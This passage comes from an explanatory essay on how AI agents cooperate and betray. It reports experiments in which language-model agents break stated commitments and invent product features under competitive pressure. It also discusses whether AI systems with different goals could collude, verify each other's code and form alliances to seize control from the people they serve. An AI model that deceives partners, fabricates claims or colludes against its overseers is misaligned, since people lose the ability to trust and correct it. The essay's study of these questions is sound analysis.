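Without a remedy, selection reduced the population's share of the possible gain from 7.2% to 2.1% over all four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o earned only 0.72 points because the other agents exploited its cooperation, so its share of the population shrank. Once it had gone, the remaining agents had nobody left to exploit and earned 1 point each.

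Selection had the opposite effect when a remedy was in place. The average rose from 58.7% to 99.2% under repetition, from 69.5% to 100% with mediators and from 80.1% to 99.9% with contracts. Models that defected at the wrong moment, or failed to delegate consistently, earned less and lost their share. The researchers couldn't run this test on reputation because its results can't be broken down into what each model earns against each other model.

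No agent learned during the simulation, so the improvement came entirely from changes in how common each of the six fixed models was. In a real market, somebody could train a new agent to exploit the surviving models, especially if they had become very trusting. Among the models tested, though, these remedies did make cooperation profitable, so users who cared only about earnings would have had no reason to switch to a model that defected more.

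### When longer memories do harm

Tewolde and colleagues' agents could see only the last three rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of visible past rounds from none to 80. They tested seven models that anyone can download and run, using similar versions of the same four games. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The prompt told the models to aim for high rewards over the long run.

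In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. The researchers classed the other ten as immune. The table gives examples of how often agents cooperated.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
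| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15% | 38% | 39% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prisoner's dilemma | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A little memory usually helped a great deal, as the theory of repeated games predicts, because an agent that remembers nothing can't punish or reward anyone. The declines came from adding more memory. They varied widely in size, and some of the 18 were as small as Mistral's in the trust game.

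Long prompts can confuse language models, so the length of the history alone might have caused the decline in cooperation. To test this, Liu and colleagues still showed the agents 80 rounds of the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the content of the history mattered more than its length. However, any player who believes in reciprocity would be kinder to a partner that had cooperated in 78 rounds, so this doesn't show that the agents responded unreasonably to the original history.

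The researchers also compared agents that wrote out their reasoning with agents that only gave a move. Writing out the reasoning often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B with an 80-round history cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. The reasoning often listed the partner's past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

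As the history grew, the agents' reasoning contained fewer words about trust and mutual benefit, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as frequent. Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds. Although all the examples came from the public goods game, the training raised the model's cooperation with 80 rounds of history in all four games. In the trust game, it rose from 35% to 100%. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever had happened in earlier rounds. An agent that did so would do well with copies of itself, but a cheat could easily exploit it.

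### Why did more information help the students in Rome?

Public records greatly increased successful cooperation among the students who played the villain's dilemma, but these agents often did no better, or did worse, with fuller records and longer histories. The added information was different, however. The students' public records covered more people but only the previous round, while the agents in *The Memory Curse* saw more and more old rounds with the same partners.

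Old defections harm cooperation if players keep punishing them, and a short memory prevents this by dropping them from view. Suppose two players each defect by mistake in 1% of rounds, and each refuses to cooperate whenever any defection is visible. If they can see the last two rounds, they see four moves, and the chance that none is a defection is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. If they can see the last 80 rounds, they see 160 moves, and the chance falls to 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 20%. Retaliation would lower it further by adding new defections.

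The students ranked the people they wanted to work with, so they could also use a bad record to avoid someone. Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random, so an agent that met a known defector could protect itself only by defecting too, which damaged its own record.

The difference may therefore be due more to the design of the experiments than to whether the players were people or machines. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people also cooperated less when their memory was too long. To test whether language models handle reputation worse than people do, researchers would need to give both the same records in the same game and let both choose their partners.

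### Announcing one thing and doing another

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents do what they say they will do. In each round, five agents wrote private plans, announced their intended moves one after another, and then chose their actual moves. The announcements were not binding, and making one did not reduce an agent's payoff. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, and they played six games for ten rounds each.

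How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. When all five agents used the same model, Claude never broke an announcement in a game that rewards everyone for matching each other's effort, but it broke 61.9% of its announcements in a game where somebody has to volunteer to accept a lower payoff. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%, and GPT's from 15.3% to 96.7%. Where agents broke their word most often, over 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the agent's own private plan.

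These plans are limited evidence of intent, because a model's written plan may not reflect how it reaches a decision. The prompt also asked for each agent's plan and its announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues caution against using their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems.

Agents can also break their word in ways that help the others. In the diner's dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally. In the paper's sample prompt, ordering the expensive meal raises an agent's score by 3.8 points and lowers each of the others' scores by 1.2. All five earn 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. GPT agents broke their word in 96.7% of cases and all ordered the expensive meal. Llama agents broke theirs in 98.4%, but they announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap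 one, so they earned almost the full 3 points.

In mixed groups, a lone Llama agent scored far below the others. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 points while they averaged 2.62. With four GPT agents, it averaged 0.82 while they averaged 2.37. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues think Llama treated announcements as commitments while the other models treated them as empty talk.

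The payoffs allow a rough check of this explanation. If the other four always ordered the expensive meal, Llama's earnings imply that it ordered the cheap one about 52% of the time among Claude agents and 31% among GPT agents. When it announced last, after hearing everyone else's promises, these figures rose to about 55% and 47%. That fits the idea that promises swayed it, particularly GPT's. But Llama agents playing each other ordered the cheap meal after hearing everyone announce the expensive one, so taking announcements literally can't fully explain Llama's behavior.

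When Claude and GPT played together, they at first promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they openly announced the expensive meal. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Honest announcements made them predictable but gave them no reason to cooperate, so they still earned only 2 points each.

### Penalties based on unreliable complaints

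Online markets have to judge sellers from customers' complaints, some of which are mistaken. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market in which language models (Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash) wrote product listings and competed for buyers. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of cases, even when told to be honest.

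The researchers tried six wordings of the instruction. Only a warning that lies would damage the seller's reputation made a large difference, and only for two of the models. Under the stronger form of pressure, the warning lowered the invention rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini, but Gemma and Llama stayed at 81% and 72%.

Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that the market could calculate without knowing which claims were true. Let *D* be the share of buyers who complain and *r* the seller's reputation, from 0 to 1. With the settings they derived, the seller's reputation falls by

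c × (1 + 3.6r) × (D − 0.075),

or by nothing if complaints are below 7.5%. The market chooses c, the overall severity.

The allowance of 7.5% protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. In the earlier formula for bonds, it brings the chance of punishing honest conduct close to zero. The factor containing *r* penalizes trusted sellers more heavily, because the researchers assumed that buyers check trusted sellers' claims less carefully and so complain less often when misled. If 27.5% of buyers complain, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.92c, while one with a reputation of 0.25 loses 0.38c.

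Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. They kept 91% under a strong flat penalty with no allowance, 89% under the same rule without its allowance, and 96% under three established reputation systems. The rule also protected buyers best on all four models when the researchers counted both misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales. It did this partly by sending fewer buyers to sellers with bad reputations, which helps even if those sellers keep lying.

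But the penalty by itself barely changed what the agents wrote. They became more honest only when the researchers added a short note after an agent's reputation had fallen, telling it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. The note did not mention honesty. When it stayed in the agent's memory, the rate of invention fell by about 60 percentage points in Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two models. A general note of the same length had no such effect.

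Explaining in the prompt how lies affect reputation and sales didn't work as well. The agents often wrote that they should correct themselves, but around half of the features they added were still invented. They needed a reminder at the right moment, whereas economic theory assumes that a seller who would lose money by lying will notice and stop. The reminder is part of the seller's own software, so a market can't simply impose it, although an owner who wants more sales would have a reason to install it.

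A seller could also lie just enough to stay within the allowance. The researchers calculated that a seller who did this perfectly would mislead about 2% of buyers. When they told language models to try it, the models lied far too much and lost their reputations. The simulation did not let them start again under new identities.

### From games to deployed agents

The prompts in these experiments strongly affected the agents' behaviour. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had four small models play a repeated game in Portuguese, much like the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played a character, such as a forgiving 45-year-old or a vengeful 27-year-old, and chatted with its partner before every move. Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Two of the models cooperated consistently, while the other two varied more. Leon and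 colleagues also cite an experiment by Proverbio and colleagues in which English prompts produced more cooperation than Arabic or Mandarin ones. The same model may therefore behave quite differently if its owner changes its character or language.

Language models have also been trained on text about these games. Tewolde and colleagues left the games' names out of their prompts and labelled the moves A0 and A1, but in an example they print, Gemini identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs alone. The agents did much better in that game than in the public goods game or the traveler's dilemma, and the researchers suspect that its frequency in the training data may be one reason. Real business partners have to work out what the other side wants and what would count as cheating without a table of payoffs, and an agent that knows the textbook answer may be no better at this than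 one that doesn't.

The stakes in these games are even harder to interpret than those in Bologna, where a student could at least spend the money. Points matter to an agent only in the sense that its prompt includes an instruction to collect them. Whether an agent would keep an agreement when its owner stood to gain a million dollars by breaking it depends on its training, its instructions and how closely anyone is watching.

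The newest models in *CoopEval* date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. GPT-4o cooperated in many games where the newer models defected, so results can change considerably from one generation to the next. Stronger models might be better at managing records and long histories, or at spotting when a betrayal will go unpunished.

None of these experiments gave agents hostages, compromising information about each other, or partners who visibly could not profit alone. Contracts come closest, since making a defector pay resembles holding a bond. Experimenters could run the venture game with an option to penalize a betrayer at the agent's own expense, and see whether agents use it once the money is gone. An agent told to maximize its points should not use it, and if its partner can read that instruction, the threat of a penalty will not deter betrayal.

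## Models and proposals for AI agents: identity, bonds and readable code

Bonds and bad reputations deter people from cheating because a person has something to lose and can't easily take on a new identity. A software agent can hold and lose money, but the loss falls on its *operator*, the person or company that runs it. The operator can also delete an agent that has cheated someone and start a copy under a new name.

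### What changes when the partner is software

If the cashier's accomplice is an AI agent, a cash deposit can still bind it, provided the operator put up the money. The agent itself is a poor hostage, because the operator may have kept a copy that would survive a threatened deletion. Compromising information works as a hostage only if the police can find and punish the operator.

Many signals become easier to produce with AI agents. A professor needs twenty years to build a convincing record of incompetence, but an operator can build a thousand records at once by running a thousand agents. A task that uses a fixed amount of computing power costs honest and dishonest operators the same, so by Spence's condition the cashier cannot use it to tell them apart.

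A record is also less informative about software than about a person. The cashier may read 500 good reviews of an agent whose operator replaced the underlying model this morning. If the operator wipes an agent's memory, the agent can't recognize a partner who cheated it last week. But copies of an agent can share a memory, so if someone cheats one copy, all of them may refuse to deal with him again.

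An agent that displays incompetence may lack either skill or permission. One that doesn't know how to launder money today may know tomorrow, because its operator can install a better model. A lack of permission is more reassuring. If an account requires two digital signatures and the agent controls only one, its partners can check that rule for themselves, much as the cashier and her colleague could if each chose half of a password.

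### When a good reputation becomes a temptation

In the venture game, a thief gains €2 from taking the loot, whatever his reputation. But customers entrust more money to an agent with a good reputation, so it has more to steal. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that decides in each period whether to serve its customers honestly or rob them and start again with a damaged reputation or a new name.

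In each period, customers entrust the agent with a value v that depends on its average review score and the length of the record behind that score. An honest agent earns a fraction f of v as its fee. A dishonest one can steal a fraction θ of v, then pay a cost k to get back into business and start again with a small volume v₀. The agent discounts future earnings by a factor of δ per period.

The calculation is simplest when reputations change so slowly that an honest agent can expect the same volume in every period. Its fees are then worth fv/(1 − δ) in total. If it would be honest under its new name, it stays honest under the old one as long as

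fv/(1 − δ) ≥ θv − k + δfv₀/(1 − δ).

In the paper's main numerical example, the fee is 6%, the agent can steal 70% of what it handles, and restarting costs 5% of the largest possible volume. A new name attracts 1% of that volume. Suppose the largest volume is $1,000 per period and δ is 0.9, one of the values Gatta and colleagues use.

An agent with the best possible reputation earns $60 per period, which is worth $600 over its whole future. If it robs its customers, it gets $700, pays $50 to restart and then earns 60 cents per period, worth another $5.40. The total is $655.40, so it steals. An agent that handles only $300 can expect $180 from honesty and $165.40 from stealing, so it stays honest. Stealing becomes more profitable than honesty once an agent handles more than about $446.

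A better reputation makes the agent less reliable here, because each dollar of volume brings it 60 cents in present and future fees, while it could steal 70 cents of that dollar. If the fee were 8%, those fees would be worth 80 cents, and a better reputation would make the agent more reliable.

The problem is worse if the agent can restart under a new name at no cost, because it can then rob the customers of each new name too, taking $7 per period. A deposit reduces the problem. Suppose the agent must deposit 10% of the volume it handles and forfeits the deposit if it steals, and that tying up the money costs it 3% of the deposit per period. The table shows the value of each choice, calculated from the model's formulas.

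| | $300 volume: honest | $300 volume: steal | $1,000 volume: honest | $1,000 volume: steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restarting costs $50, no deposit** | $180 | $165.40 | $600 | $655.40 |
| **Restarting is free, no deposit** | $180 | $273 | $600 | $763 |
| **Restarting costs $50, 10% deposit** | $171 | $135.13 | $570 | $555.13 |

With these numbers, a deposit of about 8% is enough to keep even the most trusted agent honest when restarting costs $50. When restarting is free, a newcomer that handles $10 needs a deposit of about 66%, because it has almost nothing else to lose. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, since a real newcomer might attract more business by behaving well.

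Gatta and colleagues also solved the model by computer for reputations that change faster. The simple formula became less accurate, but larger deposits still generally shrank the range of reputations at which stealing is worthwhile. Stealing was generally more tempting when an agent could keep its old name afterwards than when it had to start again. One terrible review barely lowers the average of a long record, so a market that only averages reviews does little to punish a well-established cheat.

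In the model, even honest agents put less effort into their work as the required deposit rises, because tying up the money makes future business less profitable. The model also assumes that a thief always forfeits its deposit and an honest agent never does. Real judges make mistakes, and the deposit must be larger when punishment is uncertain.

### A public register of agents

Agents that belong to different companies need a way to look each other up. ERC-8004 is a standard for doing this on *blockchains*, public ledgers that no single company controls. It provides separate registries for agents' identities, reviews and independent checks of their work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the standard's use on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from its launch on 29 January 2026 until 13 May.

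By then the identity registries contained 173,473 agents, but few seemed to do anything. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed a service. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

Anyone except an agent's owner or authorized operator can review it, without showing that they have used it. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the reviews came without evidence of a payment or a task. Some reviewers gave marks out of 100, some gave marks out of 5, and some entered the agent's revenue in dollars. Because the registry takes a plain average of whichever reviews a customer selects, one extreme number can ruin a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

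A customer could ignore numbers above 100, but this wouldn't help much. On Base, one more perfect review would lift the typical agent's average to 90, and posting it costs about a quarter of a cent. The agent's owner isn't allowed to post it, but he can do so from a second account. There was not yet much to steal, however, since the median agent on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received 70 cents.

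To estimate how many reviewers were the same people using different accounts, they looked for accounts that received their first funds from a common source. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB and 90.6% on Base. Without the flagged reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have had none. A common source doesn't prove a common owner, since two strangers might have bought their first coins from the same exchange. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks automated.

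ERC-8004's specification warns that unfiltered averages of reviews are easy to manipulate, and it leaves the filtering to other services. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying every review to a payment or a completed task, and making reviews more expensive as their influence grows. Tying reviews to payments would exclude people who have never paid the agent, but an operator could pay his own agent from a second account and lose only the transaction fee.

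The standard also makes an agent's identity a transferable token, so an operator who plans to retire can sell the agent's good reputation, much as in Tadelis's remedy for cheating in the last round. But the buyer may plan to use that reputation to cheat trusting customers for one last round.

### Escrow and insurance, step by step

Customers who can't rely on an agent's reputation can try to limit what they might lose. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard procedure for this. In its example, a user called Andy wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars.

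1. Andy's assistant, which is also a software agent, negotiates with the exchange agent. They agree on a fee of $2, and both sign the same terms.
2. The fee goes into escrow until the work is done.
3. An insurer offers to cover the $10 for a premium of 20 cents, provided that the exchange agent deposits $1.
4. Once Andy has paid the premium and the exchange agent has made its deposit, the $10 can be released. Andy's assistant can't release it alone, because either Andy or the insurer must also approve.
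5. The exchange agent submits a bank receipt, and an evaluator checks it against the terms. If everything is in order, the agent receives its fee and gets its deposit back. If not, Andy gets the fee back and can claim a covered loss from the insurer, up to an agreed limit, and the agent may lose its deposit.

Escrow alone would protect only the fee, because the exchange agent needs the $10 to do the job. The deposit is too small to deter the agent from stealing the $10, since it would lose only the $2 fee and the $1 deposit. Andy is safe because the insurer would compensate him if it did.

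The insurer therefore takes over Andy's problem. If it covers the full $10 and keeps the deposit, each theft costs it $9, so a 20-cent premium covers its losses only if fewer than one job in 45 ends in theft. It has to know which agents are that reliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that an insurer that can't tell will attract the least reliable agents, because they know the premium is low for their risk. The paper favors audits over questionnaires, which policyholders often answer incorrectly, sometimes on purpose.

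*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes a decentralized insurance mechanism for markets in which agents deal with each other. An insurer that puts up an agent's deposit in return for a premium can help an honest operator who has little money. The insurer loses the deposit if the agent cheats, so it also has a reason to inspect the agent first. But an operator who has paid only a premium has less to lose than one who put up the deposit himself, unless the insurer can recover the money from him or charge him more next time.

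Afroze, in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, reports that the commercial insurers AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI-related liabilities from standard corporate policies, and that specialized policies are still rare. One start-up, AIUC, is trying to build a market for specialized policies around a safety standard for agents that outsiders can audit, according to Fortune (2025).

### Who decides that an agent has broken its word?

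Someone has to decide whether the agent did what it promised. Andy's deal names an evaluator in advance, which works only if both sides trust the evaluator. In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) try to leave as little as possible to anyone's judgment.

Suppose an agent maintains a customer's database. Before it starts, its operator registers a contract that says which tables the agent may touch, how to restore them, which losses are covered and how to calculate the payment, up to $1,000. The operator also locks $10,000 in a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that releases money only under fixed rules. If the agent deletes too many rows, the system first restores what it can from a backup. The registered formula is then applied to signed records of the deletion and restoration to calculate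 compensation for any rows and working time the customer has still lost.

The customer files a claim and puts down a deposit of her own. For a limited time, anyone who thinks the claim is false can challenge it by putting down a deposit too. If nobody challenges it, the smart contract pays her, even if the operator objects. If someone does, arbitrators can decide the dispute, and the loser pays.

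If a successful challenger wins the deposit behind a false claim, outsiders have a financial reason to check claims, unlike a betrayed thief, who has to pay to inform on his partner. Suppose each side deposits $100, the winner takes the loser's deposit, and checking a claim costs $20. A challenger who believes the claim is false with probability p expects to gain 100p − 100(1 − p) − 20, so he will challenge only if p is above 60%. If checking costs more than $100, nobody will challenge even an obvious lie. When Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated false claims with nobody to challenge them, losses were about five times as high as in their ordinary simulation.

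The signed records may also be false. The operator can't easily forge them if the company that hosts the database signs them, but if only the operator's own software does, the claim has to go to arbitration. All the records in the paper's tests on real database and coding software were of this weaker kind.

A bond may also be too small when an operator runs many copies of the same agent. A bond of $10,000 covers ten claims of $1,000, which may be enough if accidents happen independently. But one flaw could make fifty copies delete the wrong rows on the same afternoon. In the simulations, a bond of ten times the maximum payment covered bursts of eight failures, but not of sixteen.

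The bonds reduced uncompensated losses by about half compared with access controls and backups alone. Ordinary escrow run by a single company did equally well, so the blockchain version has an advantage only if the parties can't agree on a company to hold the money. It excludes stolen data and irreversible transfers of money, because those losses are hard to limit in advance. It therefore covers an honest agent's accidents much better than the kind of betrayal the cashier fears.

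Most of these arrangements have not yet had to withstand a determined cheat with real money at stake.

| Arrangement | Status |
|---|---|
| ERC-8004 identities and reviews | In public use since January 2026, with many inactive agents and suspicious reviews |
| ERC-8004 independent checks | Not running on the three main blockchains by 13 May 2026 |
| Deposits in Gatta and colleagues' model | Mathematical analysis and computer calculations |
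| Hua and colleagues' escrow and insurance procedure | Published code and a simulation |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues' bonds | Prototype on a test network, with simulated losses and a stand-in for the arbitrators |
| Hu and Chen's insurance mechanism | Proposal |
| Commercial insurance for agents | Early and not widely available |

### Programs that can read each other

Unlike people, software can also let a partner read the instructions that will determine its choice. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves.

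In the venture game, the cashier could submit a program that enters and shares if her partner's program is identical to it, and otherwise stays out. If her colleague submits the same program, they both enter, and each earns €6.50. If he changes his program so that it takes the loot, the two no longer match, so hers stays out and he gets €4.50. Neither can gain by changing programs, so two selfish strangers can cooperate in a single round without a bond, a reputation or a court. The mediator in *CoopEval* achieved something similar, but the players had to hand their moves to a third party.

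Tennenholtz proved a result much like the folk theorem, but for players who meet only once. As in repeated games, the possible equilibria include unfair bargains and staying out.

The cashier's program is also brittle. If her colleague adds a blank line to his copy, the programs no longer match and both players stay at home. Agents written separately by two companies would almost never cooperate this way, even if both were willing.

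Her program could instead run her colleague's program to see what it does. But if his does the same, hers runs his, which runs hers, and so on without end. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) by making the program cooperate in a small fraction of cases without running the other program. Adapted to the venture game, her program enters and shares 5% of the time regardless of what his would do. The rest of the time, it runs his program against hers, and it enters and shares only if his does so in that run.

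When two such programs meet, the chain of runs ends as soon as one of them cooperates without looking, which takes 20 steps on average. The program one step back cooperates in response, and so does every program before it, so both players end up sharing. If a program always takes the loot, its partner cooperates only 5% of the time. It then averages €7.50, because the coin toss gives it €8.50 if it guards the loot and €6.50 if its partner does. The rest of the time it gets €4.50. Its overall average is therefore 0.05 × 7.5 + 0.95 × 4.5 = €4.65, much less than the €6.50 it would earn by sharing. Blank lines no longer matter, because the program responds to what its partner does.

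Both versions assume that the program a player shows is the one that will make the move, but an operator could show a cooperative program and run another. Smart contracts come closest to meeting this condition, since anyone can read the code on the blockchain and check whether anybody has the power to change it. A language model is much harder to read because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers. A partner who had all of them could test the model in many situations but might miss the one in which it cheats. The model might also behave differently if it could tell a test from the real venture.

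### Would AI systems with different goals betray each other?

People who worry about powerful AI systems disagree about whether systems with different goals would keep each other in check. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that they would not, because sufficiently intelligent systems could reason about each other's code and cooperate among themselves, excluding people, who can't do this. Eric Drexler argued in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that such cooperation is far from automatic, particularly among many systems with different roles and knowledge.

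Their disagreement depends partly on whether the systems could verify each other's intentions. If they could, program equilibrium suggests that they might cooperate even if they were entirely selfish and never met again. Otherwise, they would be in the cashier's position: a system's willingness to betray the people it works for would give its prospective allies reason to suspect that it might betray them too.

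An alliance also has to hold after it succeeds. Suppose two systems agree to seize something and divide it equally. Once they have it, the stronger one may no longer need the weaker one. The weaker one can foresee this and refuse to join, which is the last-round problem again. Those who expect alliances reply that the two could jointly build a third system that serves both their goals in agreed proportions, and hand everything over to it. They would then need to trust only that system, which both could inspect during construction, but each would have to be sure that the other had not hidden anything in it.

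If one informer can ruin a plan, and each of 20 systems independently has a 95% chance of staying loyal, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. People could reduce that chance further by rewarding informers, as prosecutors do with leniency. But systems that learned from similar data may not decide independently. If one stays loyal, the others may well do the same, so the chance that all 20 do could be close to 95%. An informer would also have to believe that people would give the promised reward, and might have no court in which to claim it.

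The two sides disagree about whether much more capable systems could cooperate without software to enforce their contracts. Experiments with present-day agents do little to settle this. The agents in *CoopEval* cooperated more once software enforced their contracts, but both sides could have predicted that result.

### Agents that want the same thing

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that large numbers of AI agents had coordinated with one another. Whether such agents need any of these remedies depends on each agent's goals.

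Suppose two agents play the venture game and both want to maximize their joint earnings. Together they earn €13 if they enter and share, €9 if they stay out, and €8.50 − €1 = €7.50 if one takes the loot. Neither has a reason to take the loot, so the backstabbing problem disappears. Each still needs to expect the other to enter, but a short message could establish that, since neither would gain by lying.

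Copies of the same model don't necessarily cooperate. In *The Memory Curse*, copies of one model often defected against each other because each had instructions to collect rewards for itself. Two copies have a common aim only if their instructions refer to the same result, such as a profit for the same owner.

Agents with a common aim may still face the selection problem. An agent that receives a message from a supposed ally has to work out whether the sender shares its aim, is an impostor, or is a copy whose operator has since changed its instructions. It can't tell from a friendly message, because an impostor could write one just as easily.

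## The public record: AI developers and governments that distrust each other

The companies and governments that build AI systems may also want to cooperate with rivals they distrust. Suppose two developers would both rather slow down and test their models carefully than race each other. Each gets 6 points if both slow down and 4 if both race. If one slows down while the other secretly races, the one that slows down gets 1 and the other gets 8. A selfish developer scores higher by racing no matter what its rival does, so if both are selfish, both race.

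In the venture game, a player who trusts alone loses nothing, but a developer that slows down alone drops from 4 points to 1. Only a penalty of more than 3 points for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does.

Some parties don't want a slowdown at all. A government that thinks the danger is small and expects to win might value the race at 7 points. It won't join a slowdown worth 6, however trustworthy its rivals are, and inspections or bonds won't change its mind. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.)

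It is also hard to tell who wants a slowdown. A developer that calls for one may mean it, or may just want its rivals to slow down.

### Courts, reporters and competition law

Developers have several advantages over the cashier and her colleague. They can sign enforceable contracts and hire auditors, and their employees may tell journalists about a breach. There are only a few leading developers, and none of them can easily change its name to escape a reputation for breaking promises. Repeated dealing should therefore help keep them honest, as long as they all expect more rounds. A developer that thinks its next model will put it permanently ahead has less reason to keep its promises, like a thief about to retire, because it expects to depend less on future cooperation.

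But the law can also prevent cooperation. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that agree to delay their products may look like a cartel. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, discusses this problem and describes a scheme in which a developer pauses some of its work if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer notifies the others, who pause related work too, and they all resume once they have adequate safeguards.

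Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or hire a single auditor to test all their models. The law could also require them to pause. An agreement between competitors is the most likely to cause antitrust trouble, while a legal duty largely avoids it.

Regulators have some reason to be suspicious, since established companies can use safety rules to keep out new competitors. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat".

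### A pledge to pause

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes its promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Outsiders would have had trouble noticing a breach, because they could see which models Anthropic released but not what it was training or how well its safeguards worked. If they had noticed one, Anthropic would mainly have lost its reputation for caution.

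Anthropic dropped the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside reviews, and Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the new version the policy's most significant update so far.

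The original pledge was like a bond that Anthropic could take back, because the policy was voluntary and Anthropic could rewrite it before a pause would require a major sacrifice. Anthropic rewrote it openly, which is better than breaking the promise in secret, and a developer that planned to cheat might have left the wording alone. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do when pausing does require a major sacrifice, and that is when Anthropic has the most reason to revise its policy.

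The change did damage Anthropic's reputation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now put no weight on any AI company's safety promises. Other developers therefore suffer part of the damage, which makes reputation a weaker restraint on the company making the decision.

A promise to pause only with a significant lead also can't stop a close race. If every developer adopted it, at most one at a time could be far enough ahead to pause, and none would pause when they were level. The competition conditions remained after the spring revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, along with the risk reports and external review.

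### Evaluators who can't punish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it.

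This is close to Schelling's advice to exchange large commitments in small instalments. A developer that admits evaluators first gives up some privacy, but it doesn't fall far behind if its rivals don't follow. Offering to go first is also some evidence of good intentions, like the voluntary inspections in Nakayachi and Watabe's experiments. OpenAI's promise is weaker evidence, because it followed a rival's.

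Evaluators make a breach more likely to come to light, but others decide what happens next. Suppose a developer can gain $200 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model a month early. Outsiders have a 10% chance of finding out without embedded evaluators and an 80% chance with them. The table shows the expected cost of skipping the test, using invented numbers.

| What happens if outsiders find out | Without evaluators | With evaluators |
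|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| The state imposes a $1 million fine | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| Customers leave, costing $100 million | $10 million | $80 million |
| A regulator blocks the model, costing $500 million | $50 million | $400 million |

The expected cost exceeds $200 million only in the last case with evaluators. In the bond condition, evaluators by themselves change only the chance of a penalty, not its size. They might increase the penalty indirectly if they could publish their findings, because customers might leave. An evaluator who may report only to the company's management adds much less.

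### An accord without a penalty

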